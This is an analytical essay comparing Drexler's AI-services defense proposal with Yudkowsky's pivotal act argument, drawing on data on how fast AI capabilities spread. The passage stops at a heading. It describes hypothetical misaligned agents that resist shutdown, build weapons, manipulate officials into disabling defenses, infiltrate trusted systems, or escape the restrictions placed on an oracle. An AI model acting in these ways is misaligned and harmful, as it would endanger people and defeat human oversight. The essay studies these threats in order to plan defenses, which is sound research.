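# Stabilizing the world with AI services, compared with the pivotal act argument

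## Two proposals for ending the period of greatest danger

AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced artificial intelligence (AI) from causing serious harm. Some people in the field expect that humans will eventually be able to build an AI system that could kill everyone or take permanent control of the world. They think that making one such system safe is only part of the problem, because humanity would also have to survive the years in which many groups could build one and any of them might fail to make it safe.

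Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early writing on nanotechnology and later a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposes getting through those years with strong defenses. People would use highly capable AI services, each limited to a bounded task, to design and run protections so strong that a hostile AI could do little damage even if someone built it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and his colleagues there argued that only a "pivotal act" would end the danger, meaning roughly a decisive action that keeps everyone else from destroying the world with AI. Yudkowsky also argued that any AI able to perform such an act is itself dangerous.

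### Why one safe project is not enough

If a careful laboratory is the first to build an AI capable of destroying the world, and keeps it under control, its competitors will still carry on working. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky (2022) lists his reasons for expecting artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can learn and do more or less anything a human can) to kill everyone. One is that two years after the leading actor gains the ability to destroy the world, five other actors will have it too. The graphics processors (GPUs) used to train AI systems are everywhere, and researchers keep improving and publishing their algorithms, so weaker and weaker actors gain the same ability. Yudkowsky thinks an agreement among the big developers to hold back would delay this but not prevent it, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped completely worldwide.

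It doesn't help either if the leading group deliberately builds a weak AI system. Yudkowsky remarks that a sponge is perfectly safe, but owning one does not stop Facebook AI Research, his usual example of a careless rival, from destroying the world six months later.

The risk of catastrophe rises with the number of actors. If each of *n* groups has an independent chance *p* of losing control of its system with fatal results, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With an invented figure of 10 percent per group, the chance of catastrophe is 47 percent for six groups and 88 percent for twenty. Real groups copy one another's methods, so their failures would not be independent, and the true total could be much lower. It would still be higher than the risk from the leader alone, and it would keep growing as long as new groups arrived.

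Yudkowsky does not derive his figures of two years and five actors, but they matter less than his claim that any lead runs out before the leader's good behavior has made anyone else safe. If only one or two organizations will be able to afford such systems for decades, the problem is much milder and may not require either proposal.

Yudkowsky's critics mostly accept that the danger is real. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch (2022) rejects the idea that the first group to develop AGI should forcibly shut down all the others, yet he accepts that if other projects keep running, one of them will probably develop unsafe AGI eventually and cause human extinction. He would reword the usual argument to refer to what "the world" allows to continue, rather than what "the group" allows, because he does not think the job belongs to a single laboratory. Drexler (2019),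 in *Reframing Superintelligence*, the report that contains his proposal, also grants that high-level AI services could make dangerous AI systems easier to build and could give new power to bad actors.

So the disagreement is about the remedy. Yudkowsky's usual illustration of a pivotal act, destroying every GPU in the world, is meant to stop people from building the dangerous system. (He says that he does not advocate it and uses it only to show roughly how much power would be necessary.) Drexler's defenses aim mainly to ensure that the system does little harm once it exists.

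### Agents and services

People in this debate most fear a misaligned agent. An agent is a system that chooses and carries out its own steps toward a goal in the world, and an AI is misaligned if it pursues goals its makers did not intend. Many different goals lead to the same intermediate ones, such as getting more money, getting more computing power, and stopping people from switching the system off. A sufficiently capable agent could therefore come into conflict with humanity over these things without being hostile to humans.

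Drexler thinks that much of the earlier discussion assumed that AI systems would be agents because the only intelligent systems anyone knew were people. In a talk also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2018) proposed looking instead at AI in practice, where research and development produces systems that perform tasks. He calls this providing a service, which means doing something that somebody wants in bounded time and with bounded resources, whatever the system's internal design.

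Drexler's clearest example is translation. A system translates chemistry textbooks better if it has a deep knowledge of chemistry, and novels better if it has a good model of human motives. Even a translator that knew more about the world than any person, and applied all of that knowledge to the next sentence of the text, would still be a mathematical function from one string of characters to another. Its task would end when it produced the translation. Drexler would call this system superintelligent-level, meaning that it performs its task far better than the best humans do, not that it is a single mind that excels at everything.

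A system can be both a service and an agent, and Drexler admits that nobody has a sharp definition of an agent. He is inclined to use the word for anything best thought of as pursuing goals, planning, and interacting with the world. A self-driving car then counts as an agent, but it also provides a service with a definite end when it takes a passenger to an address. He deliberately picks a hard case, the military use of AI, and imagines agents that execute tactics at machine speed. Planning systems give human commanders a range of strategic options to choose from, with different trade-offs between military effect, civilian deaths and international opinion. Some of the parts are plainly agents, so the safety in this example comes from limiting each task and having humans make the large decisions.

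This is part of a wider model called Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), in which general intelligence consists of a growing set of services, including the service of developing new ones. Drexler argues that if advances in AI will gradually automate all human tasks, they will also gradually automate the AI research tasks that people still do. AI would then speed up the improvement of AI without requiring an agent that rewrites itself. Drexler concludes that superintelligent-level services will, or readily could, exist before superintelligent-level agents.

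"Will" is a stronger claim than "readily could". The argument about automation shows that a route without such agents exists, but it does not by itself show that every developer will take it. The order of events matters a great deal to the proposal, because defenders who acquire powerful services only after the first rogue agent appears will have had no time to prepare.

### Decisive strategic advantage and singleton

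Both sides also borrow the concept of a decisive strategic advantage from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014). It means a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder dominate the world completely. Whether a lead is large enough depends on what everyone else has. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* gives the example of a technology that would have been enough in the year 1000 but might not be today. The entry also cautions that dominating the world may be much harder than destroying it. An AI that could never dominate the world might still be able to wreck it, perhaps destroying itself in the process, so the absence of a dominant actor does not show that the world is safe.

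Drexler accepts that automated AI research could put the first contender in a race far ahead of the second, and that this lead could give the first a decisive strategic advantage. But he denies that powerful AI must have this result, which he says depends on how events unfold and partly on what people choose to do.

A holder of such an advantage might establish a singleton. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy and to exert effective control over the major features of its domain. A world government with enough power would fit the definition, so the agency need not be an AI or a tyrant. The concept is relevant to both proposals because whoever can reliably stop every group on Earth from endangering the rest has gone some way toward being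 a singleton.

### What would end the acute risk period

The phrase "acute risk period" comes from a strategy statement that MIRI published with its fundraising appeal in December 2017. MIRI (2017) reasoned backward from the outcome it wanted, which was for humanity to eventually work out what the best long-run future is and bring it about. At present, people can say very little about that future with confidence, and anyone who rushed to lock in an answer would probably make a catastrophic mistake. MIRI therefore argued that humanity needs a stable period in which to improve its judgment and solve the problem of aligning fully autonomous AI. That period cannot begin until the acute risk ends, because a significant chance of AGI causing an existential catastrophe within a few decades forces people to decide in a hurry.

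The rest of the statement describes how MIRI thought this would most likely happen. A project with strong security, trustworthy leadership and a comfortable technical lead builds what MIRI called a minimal aligned AGI, with only the capabilities necessary for the job. The project gives the system a fairly small set of concrete scientific and engineering tasks, which produce a technology that ends the period of greatest danger. MIRI said that other routes, though less probable, also deserved some resources. This plan is more limited than one might expect from Drexler's opponents, but MIRI differs from Drexler over how powerful and general even the minimal system must be.

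MIRI offered no test for when the acute risk period is over, but its reasons for wanting to end the period imply most of one. The period is the time during which some actor could build a world-destroying AI and nothing reliably prevents it. It would end if nobody could build such an AI any longer. It would presumably also end if people could still build one but standing defenses kept it from doing irreparable harm, so long as those defenses kept pace with better attackers. One laboratory having a well-behaved system would not be enough, and neither would a five-year moratorium, unless the world used those five years to put lasting protection in place. The protection need not be permanent, but it has to last long enough for the unhurried work that MIRI wanted the stable period for.

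Drexler proposes standing defenses. He calls the result an AI-stable world, where security services keep people physically safe even from hostile superintelligent agents. He sketches a path that starts with simulated contests between attackers and defenders, followed by deploying defenses in advance, and then continuing surveillance and enforcement. Unlike MIRI's route, this path does not assume that anyone has learned how to align an AGI.

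### How the debate developed

Drexler wrote his report as a series of documents that he shared online between December 2016 and November 2018, largely in response to discussions among AI safety researchers and in places to Bostrom's book. The Future of Humanity Institute published them together in 2019. MIRI's strategy statement appeared while he was still writing. By late 2021, Yudkowsky's definition of a pivotal act covered only good events that decisively secure a win or drastically raise its probability. He discussed such acts at length with the AI researcher Richard Ngo in September 2021, and this exchange opens the main series of MIRI's *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*. MIRI posted the last transcript in the series, *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022), in March 2022. Critch's first reply, published on April 19, 2022, addressed an argument he had heard from dozens of people.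 Yudkowsky's list, *AGI Ruin*, followed on June 5. Critch published a second reply, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), twelve days later. It quotes the list and proposes that many institutions acting in steps could bring about the change that Yudkowsky expects from a single act.

Drexler finished his report more than two years before Yudkowsky set out the pivotal act argument in his list. Drexler was arguing against the older picture of advanced AI as one powerful, self-improving agent. The two men's main texts do not contain an exchange between them, so anyone comparing the proposals has to construct one.

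### The two questions

To end the acute risk period, AI services would have to be strong enough to hold off superintelligent agents, reach wherever someone might build one, and be in place before the first attack. If they fell short on any of these counts, the measures Drexler describes would be useful precautions but would not end the period.

If AI services can build a worldwide security system that permanently removes the danger, building it might simply be a pivotal act described in gentler terms. Drexler's approach seems to promise safer tools, steps that people can correct, authority shared among many parties and less provocation to rivals, but each of these advantages has to be compatible with defenses that actually work. If none of them is, Yudkowsky's warning about any AI capable of a pivotal act would, if it is right, apply to Drexler's services too.

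## How Drexler's security services would work

In Drexler's scenario, people already have superintelligent-level services when a superintelligent agent appears, and can use them for strategic advice and protection. In the older scenarios he argues against, the agent improves itself to a superintelligent level while everyone else has only weak AI, so nobody can match its planning or engineering.

### The argument in four premises

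Drexler's argument has four premises:

1. Superintelligent-level services can exist before dangerous superintelligent agents do.
2. People can use those services to strengthen their defenses.
3. If nobody opposes the preparations, the defenses can become very strong.
4. Strong defenses that are already in place can hold dangerous agents in check.

He concludes that humans could coexist with superintelligent agents that do not share their values.

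Drexler thinks services can come first mainly because of the gradual automation of AI research, but also because of incentives. Anyone with the technology to build a superintelligent agent can also use it to build services. If services already perform the tasks people want done, an agent adds little of value, so he expects agents to arrive after services have spread.

Drexler argues from Bostrom's orthogonality thesis that AI services could strengthen defenses. The thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can serve more or less any goal. It applies equally to attackers, so it does not show that defenders would gain an advantage. Drexler also wants defenses that threaten nobody, unlike many of today's. A country that deters its enemies with nuclear missiles makes itself safer by making them less safe, and they may respond by building more missiles, a problem political scientists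 call the security dilemma. Drexler hopes that superintelligent-level design could produce protection that is impartial and purely defensive.

Drexler's premise about preparation describes what people could achieve if nobody opposed them, so the argument also requires that nobody opposes them, or at least that nobody succeeds in stopping them. Drexler is optimistic because resources and security are useful to a civilization whatever else it wants, so civilization as a whole could put enormous effort into defense. But rival states may not act together, and Drexler deliberately sets aside the question of what people would want and do.

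Drexler's conclusion is therefore about what is possible. It counters the view that a superintelligent agent is bound to win, but it includes no estimate of how likely the world is to prepare in time.

### How a superpower disappears

Many people fear that a superintelligent agent would overpower everyone else. Drexler's answer starts from the definition of a "superpower" in Bostrom's book. Bostrom lists six strategically important tasks: amplifying intelligence, economic production, developing technology, planning strategy, hacking software and manipulating people. An agent has a superpower at one of them only if its ability substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of global civilization.

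Two agents therefore cannot have the same superpower at once. Suppose, as a simplification, that abilities can be measured and added up, and call the actors' abilities *c*₁, *c*₂, *c*₃ and so on. The first actor has the superpower only if *c*₁ > *c*₂ + *c*₃ + …, and the second only if *c*₂ > *c*₁ + *c*₃ + …. These conditions cannot both hold, because the first implies *c*₁ > *c*₂ and the second implies *c*₂ > *c*₁.

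An actor can also lose a superpower without becoming any weaker. An agent that develops weapons 1,000 times as fast as all of today's laboratories together would have a superpower if it were released today. The same agent would have none in a world whose defenders already ran services 5,000 times as fast as today's laboratories. Drexler calls an ability that is enormous by present standards a supercapability. He thinks superintelligence reliably brings supercapabilities, but a superpower also requires everyone else to be far behind, which people may be able to prevent.

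Drexler expects other AI systems usually would not be far behind a dangerous one. An AI design is software, which people can copy, train on different data and run for many purposes. A dangerous system would therefore normally appear in a world with many other systems of similar ability, where total AI capacity was much greater than that of the dangerous system.

An agent without a superpower can still do terrible damage, because destroying something often takes less ability than protecting it. In the example above, a ratio of 5,000 to 1,000 might not be enough. Drexler would therefore give the defenders "arbitrarily large advantages in resources", including more intelligence gathering, planning and equipment in the field. In hacking, he thinks defenders may not need to outnumber attackers, because some practical operating systems already come with mathematical proofs of security. Such a proof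 covers only the properties written into it, and it assumes that the hardware works as described.

### Four steps toward an AI-stable world

Drexler describes, in abstract terms, four steps that would lead to an AI-stable world. As an invented example, suppose a rogue agent might rent a warehouse and secretly build small armed drones to attack a city. The figures that follow are round numbers chosen for illustration.

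The preparation begins with design contests in simulation. A red team of superintelligent-level systems invents attacks, and a blue team invents defenses and works out what it would take to block each attack with a good margin of safety. Drexler would give the attackers an advantage in quality, for instance by assuming that their untested inventions always work, and give the defenders far more equipment, since defenders who start early could have that advantage in reality. In the drone case, the red team looks for the cheapest drone that could do serious harm and finds one that takes 100 kilowatt-hours of electricity, 1 kilogram of battery cells and one guidance chip to make. The blue team finds that five interceptors for each drone are enough, even if no drone ever malfunctions.

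People then build the defenses before any attacker exists, and they build more than was needed in the contests. The city installs 10,000 interceptors, enough to stop 2,000 drones arriving at once.

Surveillance continues after that. The defenders do not have to find out what the people or machines in the warehouse intend, or even what they are making. They need a reliable upper limit on what the warehouse could make. Over a month of 30 days, they observe these supplies going in:

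| Input | Monthly supply | Least that one drone needs | Most drones possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 72,000 kilowatt-hours | 100 kilowatt-hours | 720 |
| Battery cells | 500 kilograms | 1 kilogram | 500 |
| Guidance chips | 300 | 1 | 300 |

The scarcest input limits the warehouse to 300 drones a month. Neither a human nor a superintelligent agent could exceed that limit if the red team found the drone design that needs the fewest supplies and no supplies get in unseen.

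Finally, the defenders use the limit to decide when to step in and how firmly. At 300 drones a month, a hidden stock could reach 1,800 after six months, which the city can still handle, but the 2,100 possible after seven months would be too many. After two months the authorities might ask to send in an inspector. If the occupants refused, the authorities could cut chip deliveries to 50 a month, which would extend the remaining time from less than 5 months to 28. They would have to seize the building only if that failed too. Drexler expects crude defenses to require harsh intervention or tight limits on everyone's physical resources, and well-designed ones to need only milder measures. The city can try mild measures first because it secured twice as much time as it was likely to need.

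The security systems carry out policies that people have chosen with AI help, and Drexler argues that this is different from putting a single AI in charge and telling it to maximize safety. (Whether services that do such demanding work can stay bounded is a separate question.)

Small changes to the example can overturn the result. Ten such warehouses could make 3,000 drones in their first month, so the defenders have to add up the limits for everyone they do not trust. An invention the red team missed could also overturn it. If one chip could guide ten drones, batteries would become the scarcest input, the monthly limit would rise to 500, and the hidden stock could reach 2,000 in four months. Drexler therefore wants the contests to come close to what Bostrom calls technological completion, which here means having at least a design for almost everything technology could do. That would be very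 hard to achieve, and even then a simulation cannot reveal an attack that depends on physics its builders left out.

### Attacks that are harder to measure

Drones suit this method because causing more destruction with them takes more power, batteries and chips. But a pathogen multiplies by itself, so a small laboratory might cause a worldwide disaster with hardly any electricity. Drexler's May 2025 essay *Coercive Cooperation* suggests stepping in earlier. Even if nobody could stop an engineered pandemic, AI systems could monitor gene synthesis everywhere and prevent anyone from making the organism. He presents this as an example of a truism: "Advanced AI resources, properly positioned, can thwart anything."

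This claim is weaker than it sounds, because it depends mostly on the words "properly positioned". One could equally say that properly positioned advanced AI resources can attack anything, and the two statements cannot both be true of the same contest. In the pandemic example, being properly positioned means already monitoring every gene-synthesis machine in the world before anyone misuses one. Drexler fairly complains that his opponents often assume superintelligent AI could do almost anything except make defense work. But he still has to show that defenders could get into position everywhere, and his essay does not do so in detail.

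Drexler admits that such a capacity to intervene suggests dystopian prospects. In a later retrospective, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he describes tools that could make surveillance less intrusive, including automatic redaction, limits on which questions an investigator may ask and how often, access that expires, and permissions that several parties must grant together. He calls the combination structured transparency. An inspection system for the warehouse might search every room and report only whether it had found weapons. The owner could keep trade secrets, but somebody would still have to decide what the system looked for and who received its reports.

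Drexler's four steps concern physical security, but Bostrom also counts manipulation among the superpowers, and monitoring electricity use would not reveal an agent that was persuading officials to switch off the defenses. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, an analysis of whether defensive AI could counter an AI capable of taking over, considers a related danger in which AI gradually infiltrates important systems before launching a coordinated strike. The warehouse method assumes that the defenders know whom to distrust, so an attacker inside a trusted supplier or the security services themselves would not appear in the table. The same analysis says that defensive AI also has to operate within legal constraints, which it describes as a fundamental disadvantage. For example, defenders who cannot search the warehouse without a warrant have to set a higher, more cautious limit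 on what might be inside.

### Risks and open questions

Drexler concedes that AI services could make dangerous AI easier to build, because a full range of services would include building superintelligent agents for anyone who asked, unless somebody imposed constraints. He also expects criminals and hostile governments to find uses for the services that nobody has yet imagined. He hopes the same technology would help defenders detect them and develop safe agents before others develop dangerous ones.

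AI services could also cause harm without an attack. One person's useful service may threaten another's job, business, privacy or military security even though nobody means any harm, and Drexler says both sides may then have legitimate interests. He also describes services that harm people while pleasing them, such as addictive games and comfortable "filter bubbles", in which people see only what they already agree with. He thinks such services may raise intractable questions about values and policy. The four steps do not address these problems, so an AI-stable world could be physically safe and still be a bad place to live.

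Drexler says his sketch raises more questions than it can explore. He does not settle what the security policies should be, how strongly to enforce them, how far they would entrench particular constitutions, or how many systems of law could coexist. Each of these depends on who commands the services. He also leaves open how the world would reach this arrangement, which he thinks depends on whether powerful and cautious actors come to see enough common interest. These omissions matter for the comparison with MIRI because a plan to end the acute risk period must include a way to put the defenses in place.

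Drexler is more definite about one benefit of strong security services. Some future AI systems might deserve to count as persons, and he thinks the services could make it unnecessary to cripple them, enslave them or prevent them from existing. People have sometimes suggested that safety would require such measures. With strong security services, humans and artificial persons could live under the same laws, which could be fairly permissive because the services would enforce them effectively.

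### Whether the defenses would be ready in time

In an early review, *Drexler on AI Risk* (2019), the blogger Peter McCluskey described Drexler's approach as a way to reduce the risk that the first very capable AGI conquers the world, and to postpone the need for a permanent solution until people have more intelligence to apply to it. He was about 50 percent confident that AI services and a normal degree of vigilance by developers would be enough to avoid a global catastrophe.

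McCluskey thought one of the weakest parts of the analysis was the assumption that fairly responsible organizations would develop comprehensive services well before anyone else could develop equally powerful AI. He noticed that another of Drexler's arguments made this less likely. Drexler estimates that existing supercomputers already have roughly the raw computing power of a human brain. If so, hardware costs might not limit powerful AI to large, cautious institutions, and a poorly funded startup might risk building an agent when Google would not.

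Drexler has returned to the subject of defense since 2024 in essays for his newsletter, which Drexler, in *AI Prospects*, devotes to the choices that advanced AI opens up. One of them, *Don't Bet the Future*, from May 2025, makes the timing look harder. It predicts the order in which advanced AI will deliver the capabilities that matter for security:

1. software with mathematical proofs that it is secure;
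2. structured transparency, which depends on trustworthy software;
3. a huge increase in manufacturing capacity;
4. the ability to design and deploy new kinds of systems on a large scale;
5. the mass deployment of defenses that others can verify are defensive.

The defenses come last because they depend on everything above them. Drexler says that fast progress could shorten the whole sequence without changing its order. He also thinks that countries could start by competing for offensive weapons and switch to defense late, using the factories and expertise they had built up by then. But an attacker may not need everything on the list. An agent that could do enormous harm with good software and a small laboratory might appear before the defenders had their factories. The argument works only if the defenses can be built and installed after the first sufficiently capable services arrive and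 before the first rogue agent does. Drexler doesn't estimate how long that interval would be or how long the defenses would take.

In *Book Review* (2019), Scott Alexander considered protection against hostile AIs the most important thing Drexler's services might provide. He imagined superintelligent systems that would notice a rogue agent, plan how to get rid of it and develop the weapons to fight it. He was less sure that such services could do this without being agents. An AI would have few past examples to learn from in planning a defense against nuclear attack, so the work seems to require a general understanding of the world. Alexander reports that Drexler thinks a system with this understanding could still be providing a service.

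Alexander also wondered whether agents might be easier to train than services. Developers who want a system that can reason about a complex world might train it by having it compete in simulated worlds, much as AlphaGo learned by playing Go against itself. He thought this training could easily produce agent-like drives. That possibility is awkward for Drexler because his preparations begin with simulated contests between attackers and defenders. The contests are meant to select designs for defenses, not to train new minds, but their organizers would have to keep them to that purpose. Alexander did not firmly conclude which kind of system would come first.

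By 2023 Drexler had become less confident about the order of events. He had expected specialized systems to provide specialized services, but a single large language model, trained on huge amounts of text, had turned out to provide many services, from translation to writing code. He wrote that general agents might be reachable more directly than he had thought, and that people would probably develop them even though services had made them less valuable. In his revised view, dangerous superintelligent agents could emerge fairly easily, and perhaps unavoidably. He still thought the services model described AI development well. But when he reviewed his report that year, he skipped the chapters on security services, so he did not say how agents being easier to develop would affect the plan for containing them.

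The general-purpose agents of 2026 are the strongest challenge to the premise that services can come well before dangerous agents. Developers now build services and agents from the same models. A model that answers questions or writes code becomes an agent when somebody gives it tools and a long task, so superintelligent-level services might exist only briefly before someone turned them into superintelligent-level agents. Drexler replies in his retrospective that most "agentic" products organize work on assigned tasks and do not pursue goals of their own. If he is right, today's agents are still services in his sense and do not refute him, but they show how little extra work it might take to build one that does pursue its own goals.

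The premise that strong defenses can hold agents in check is also harder to rely on, because it applies only to defenses already in place. If agents arrive soon after services, the city in the example may have run its simulations but not yet bought its interceptors. The same general-purpose systems make it more plausible that AI can help with defense, since a system that can search for attacks can also search for ways to block them. They have little effect on the premise about unopposed preparation, which depends mostly on what governments and companies choose to do.

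## The pivotal act and the argument that one is needed

Drexler's defenses take time to build, and he leaves open whether there will be enough. Yudkowsky expects a short period in which only one or a few groups control an AI powerful enough to destroy the world. He argues that they have to use it then to stop everyone else from destroying the world with another such AI.

### A guarded definition

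Yudkowsky defines a pivotal act as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. In practice this means an action that decisively secures a good future for humanity or drastically raises the chance of one. (He originally used "pivotal" for catastrophes on the same scale as well, but researchers kept needing a word for the good events alone.)

Yudkowsky calls the definition "guarded" because he expects people to stretch it. Suppose a funder who worries about human extinction offers grants for AI safety. An applicant might prefer to write about robotic trucks and unemployment, since that paper is much easier to finish than one on controlling something smarter than its makers. The applicant could argue that unemployment slows economic growth, that slow growth makes countries more hostile to each other, and that hostility makes an AI arms race harder to avoid. Even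 if every link were true, the paper would barely affect humanity's chances of survival. He is suspicious of any argument that a project helps by adding a little to something large and good, such as economic growth or friendship between nations, that many other things also affect.

One of Yudkowsky's examples is an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. In his dialogue, Alice and Bob consider how an untrusted oracle might escape its restrictions, and they keep adding more. They end up with a machine that can only output proofs, in standard set theory, of theorems its users chose beforehand. A program checks each proof and then discards it, so the users learn only that the theorem is provable. The machine may well be safe, but there is no obvious way to save the world by learning that certain theorems are provable. Its defenders could say that it would advance mathematics, which helps with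 AI alignment. Yudkowsky answers that mathematics has many other inputs and that AI developers would carry on as before. He allows that somebody might think of a brilliant use for the oracle, in which case MIRI would make it a research priority.

Another example shows that a pivotal act need not guarantee a good outcome. Suppose an AI can build advanced nanotechnology, but its makers have kept it from modeling human minds in any detail. They have it build a device that scans human brains and runs them as software, and they use the device to run fifty researchers at 10,000 times normal speed. In one week, each researcher would have about 190 years to think. The fifty might still fail to solve the alignment problem, so this neither saves nor destroys the world. Yudkowsky counts it as pivotal because there would otherwise be no such researchers, and because they could check their work without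 hurrying while everyone outside was still in a race.

He also counts as pivotal acts making some people significantly smarter than anyone alive today and preventing all hostile superintelligences from arising, ideally only temporarily. Curing cancer and making a billion dollars on the stock market do not count. He lists a world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies as a borderline case.

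Yudkowsky compares AI development to dealing cards from a deck with a few aces. An ace is a superintelligence, red if it turns out well for humanity and black if it turns out badly. The other cards are lesser systems, such as a program that plays great chess. The dealing continues until an ace appears or another card stops the game.

A little algebra shows why he thinks most cards hardly matter. Suppose each card has a chance *a* of being an ace, and a fraction *r* of the aces are red. The first ace might be the first card, the second, the third and so on, so the chance that it is red is

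*ar* + (1 − *a*)*ar* + (1 − *a*)²*ar* + … = *r*.

The odds of a good ending don't depend on *a*, so dealing more slowly or adding ordinary cards to the deck only makes the game longer. A card that raises *r* from 10 percent to 90 percent is pivotal, and Yudkowsky pictures the fifty researchers as possibly achieving this. He says that a card raising the chance of a red ace from 50 percent to 51 percent would be highly desirable but not pivotal.

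He sets no threshold between these two cases, so people could agree on what a project would achieve and still disagree on whether it was pivotal. The card game treats *r* as fixed throughout the dealing. If safety researchers learn something useful every year, slower dealing gives them more years to learn, which raises *r*.

### The argument in six statements

Items 4 to 9 of *AGI Ruin* contain the argument that someone has to perform a pivotal act. It comes down to six statements:

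1. Within a few years of the first actor becoming able to destroy the world with AI, several others become able to do it too.
2. If careful actors hold back or build only weak systems, they delay the disaster without preventing it.
3. Therefore the first actors to have such an AI must use it, while they are still few, to stop everyone else from destroying the world.
4. No AI that is passively safe, meaning harmless simply because of its limits, can do that.
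5. An AI that can do it could also kill everyone, even if its makers want it for one task only.
6. Therefore somebody must align a dangerous AI well enough for it to carry out the act.

The word "must" refers to what survival requires. Yudkowsky is pessimistic that anyone will manage it.

### How fast the ability spreads

The claim that several actors will soon be able to build world-destroying AI is empirical. It would be false if one actor kept its lead for decades, or if building such an AI took resources that only one government could ever gather. Nobody can test the claim directly before such an AI exists, but researchers can measure how long rivals take to match the leader's present abilities.

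Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-5, from the company OpenAI, scored 150 when it came out on August 7, 2025. By late April 2026, at least five other organizations had released a model with that score or a higher one:

| Organization | Model | Days after GPT-5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 103 | 153.5 |
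| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 182 | 155.3 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 244 | 155.1 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.6 | 256 | 151.6 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.6 Max (preview) | 256 | 150.2 |

Yudkowsky expected five other actors to catch up within two years, and on this measure they took less than nine months. The scores are uncertain by several points, so Alibaba may not quite belong on the list. Meta owns Facebook AI Research, the rival Yudkowsky worries about. Two months after Anthropic released its model, Meta's model came within 0.2 points of it.

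Moonshot, a Chinese company, publishes Kimi K2.6 as an open-weight model, so anyone can download its parameters, run it and modify it. A release like this gives everyone with enough hardware the model's abilities at the same time. Epoch found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. For each day in that period, Epoch identified the most recent leading model that the best open model had plausibly matched, meaning that the open model came out ahead in at least 5 percent of statistical resamples. When Epoch required a strictly higher score instead, the average lag was six months. An earlier Epoch analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found an average lag of three months, so open models are not obviously catching up.

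The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka got a similar result from a different index. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), he reports that the best open-weight model on December 3, 2026, had a score that a closed model first reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model was 177 days behind.

The true gaps are probably larger. Epoch cautions that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder to score well on public ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, compares public and private tests and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that correction applied to Epoch's average gap, it would rise from four months to nearly eight. Leading companies also keep some of their best models private, so public indexes can't include them. But even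 a one-year lag would be well within Yudkowsky's two years.

Hacking results are more relevant to a model's ability to cause destruction than general test scores are. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released by the Chinese company Zhipu AI in June 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as the best closed models from February 2026. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got about as far as a closed model from November 2025. AISI therefore estimates that leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. It warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities.

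Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind on Epoch's index of hacking ability, according to Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Researchers at Anthropic followed the spread of one particular skill, building complete and sophisticated software attacks without human help. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, write that Anthropic had announced the first model with this skill five months earlier and that GLM-5.3 now had strong abilities of the same kind. (Anthropic competes with Zhipu, but its dates are easy to check.)

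Followers still do much worse on the hardest tasks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a joint test by CAISI and AISI in which another open-weight model could not complete the hardest levels of an attack on the Chrome browser's code. But when the leaders are improving quickly, a wide gap in scores can amount to a lead of only a few months.

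Yudkowsky also claims that weaker and weaker actors gain the ability as time passes, and some evidence supports this too. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier systems within a year or less. Developers also can't undo a release. AISI points out that once people have copies of an open-weight model, they can remove its safeguards and run it where nobody monitors them.

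At present levels of ability, leads last for months, and Yudkowsky's figure of two years looks high. This could change as AI nears the dangerous level. A leader whose AI did most of its research might extend its lead, and a four-month lead would matter far more if progress were ten times as fast. Followers who learn partly from the leaders' published models would also lose that help if the leaders stopped publishing.

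Short leads are also a problem for Yudkowsky's remedy, because the first group has to act while few others have such an AI. If it is four to eight months ahead, it has only that long to align its system, choose an act and carry it out. A pivotal act seems more necessary when the ability spreads faster, but there is also less time to perform one.

### Why holding back is not enough

The claim that restraint only delays the disaster is a strategic one about how some actors will behave when others hold back. An agreement that everyone joined and inspectors could enforce would refute it. Yudkowsky himself makes an exception for a complete worldwide halt.

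Yudkowsky's own list of pivotal acts includes stopping hostile superintelligences for a time, so delay alone must have some value. That value depends mainly on how long the delay lasts and whether anyone escapes it. Suppose the chance of a red ace starts at 10 percent and researchers would raise it by two percentage points for each year of delay. A one-year pause would bring it to 12 percent, which by Yudkowsky's standard is desirable but not pivotal. A forty-year pause would bring it to 90 percent, as much as he hopes for from the fifty researchers. These numbers are invented, but they show that restraint and a pivotal act can differ only in degree.

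A forty-year pause would be very hard to maintain. Governments could find and inspect vast data centers, but Epoch's finding about consumer graphics cards suggests that they would have to look for smaller installations every year unless they also stopped people from improving the algorithms.

Some people expect companies to build harmless products because they think most consumers want a voice-operated assistant and have no use for a general AI. Yudkowsky similarly replies that selling assistants doesn't stop anyone from developing a general AI later. His reply also applies to Drexler's point that superintelligent agents would add little of value in a world full of good services. Weak demand might make such agents rarer or delay them, but a single group that built one anyway could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

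### What the GPU example is for

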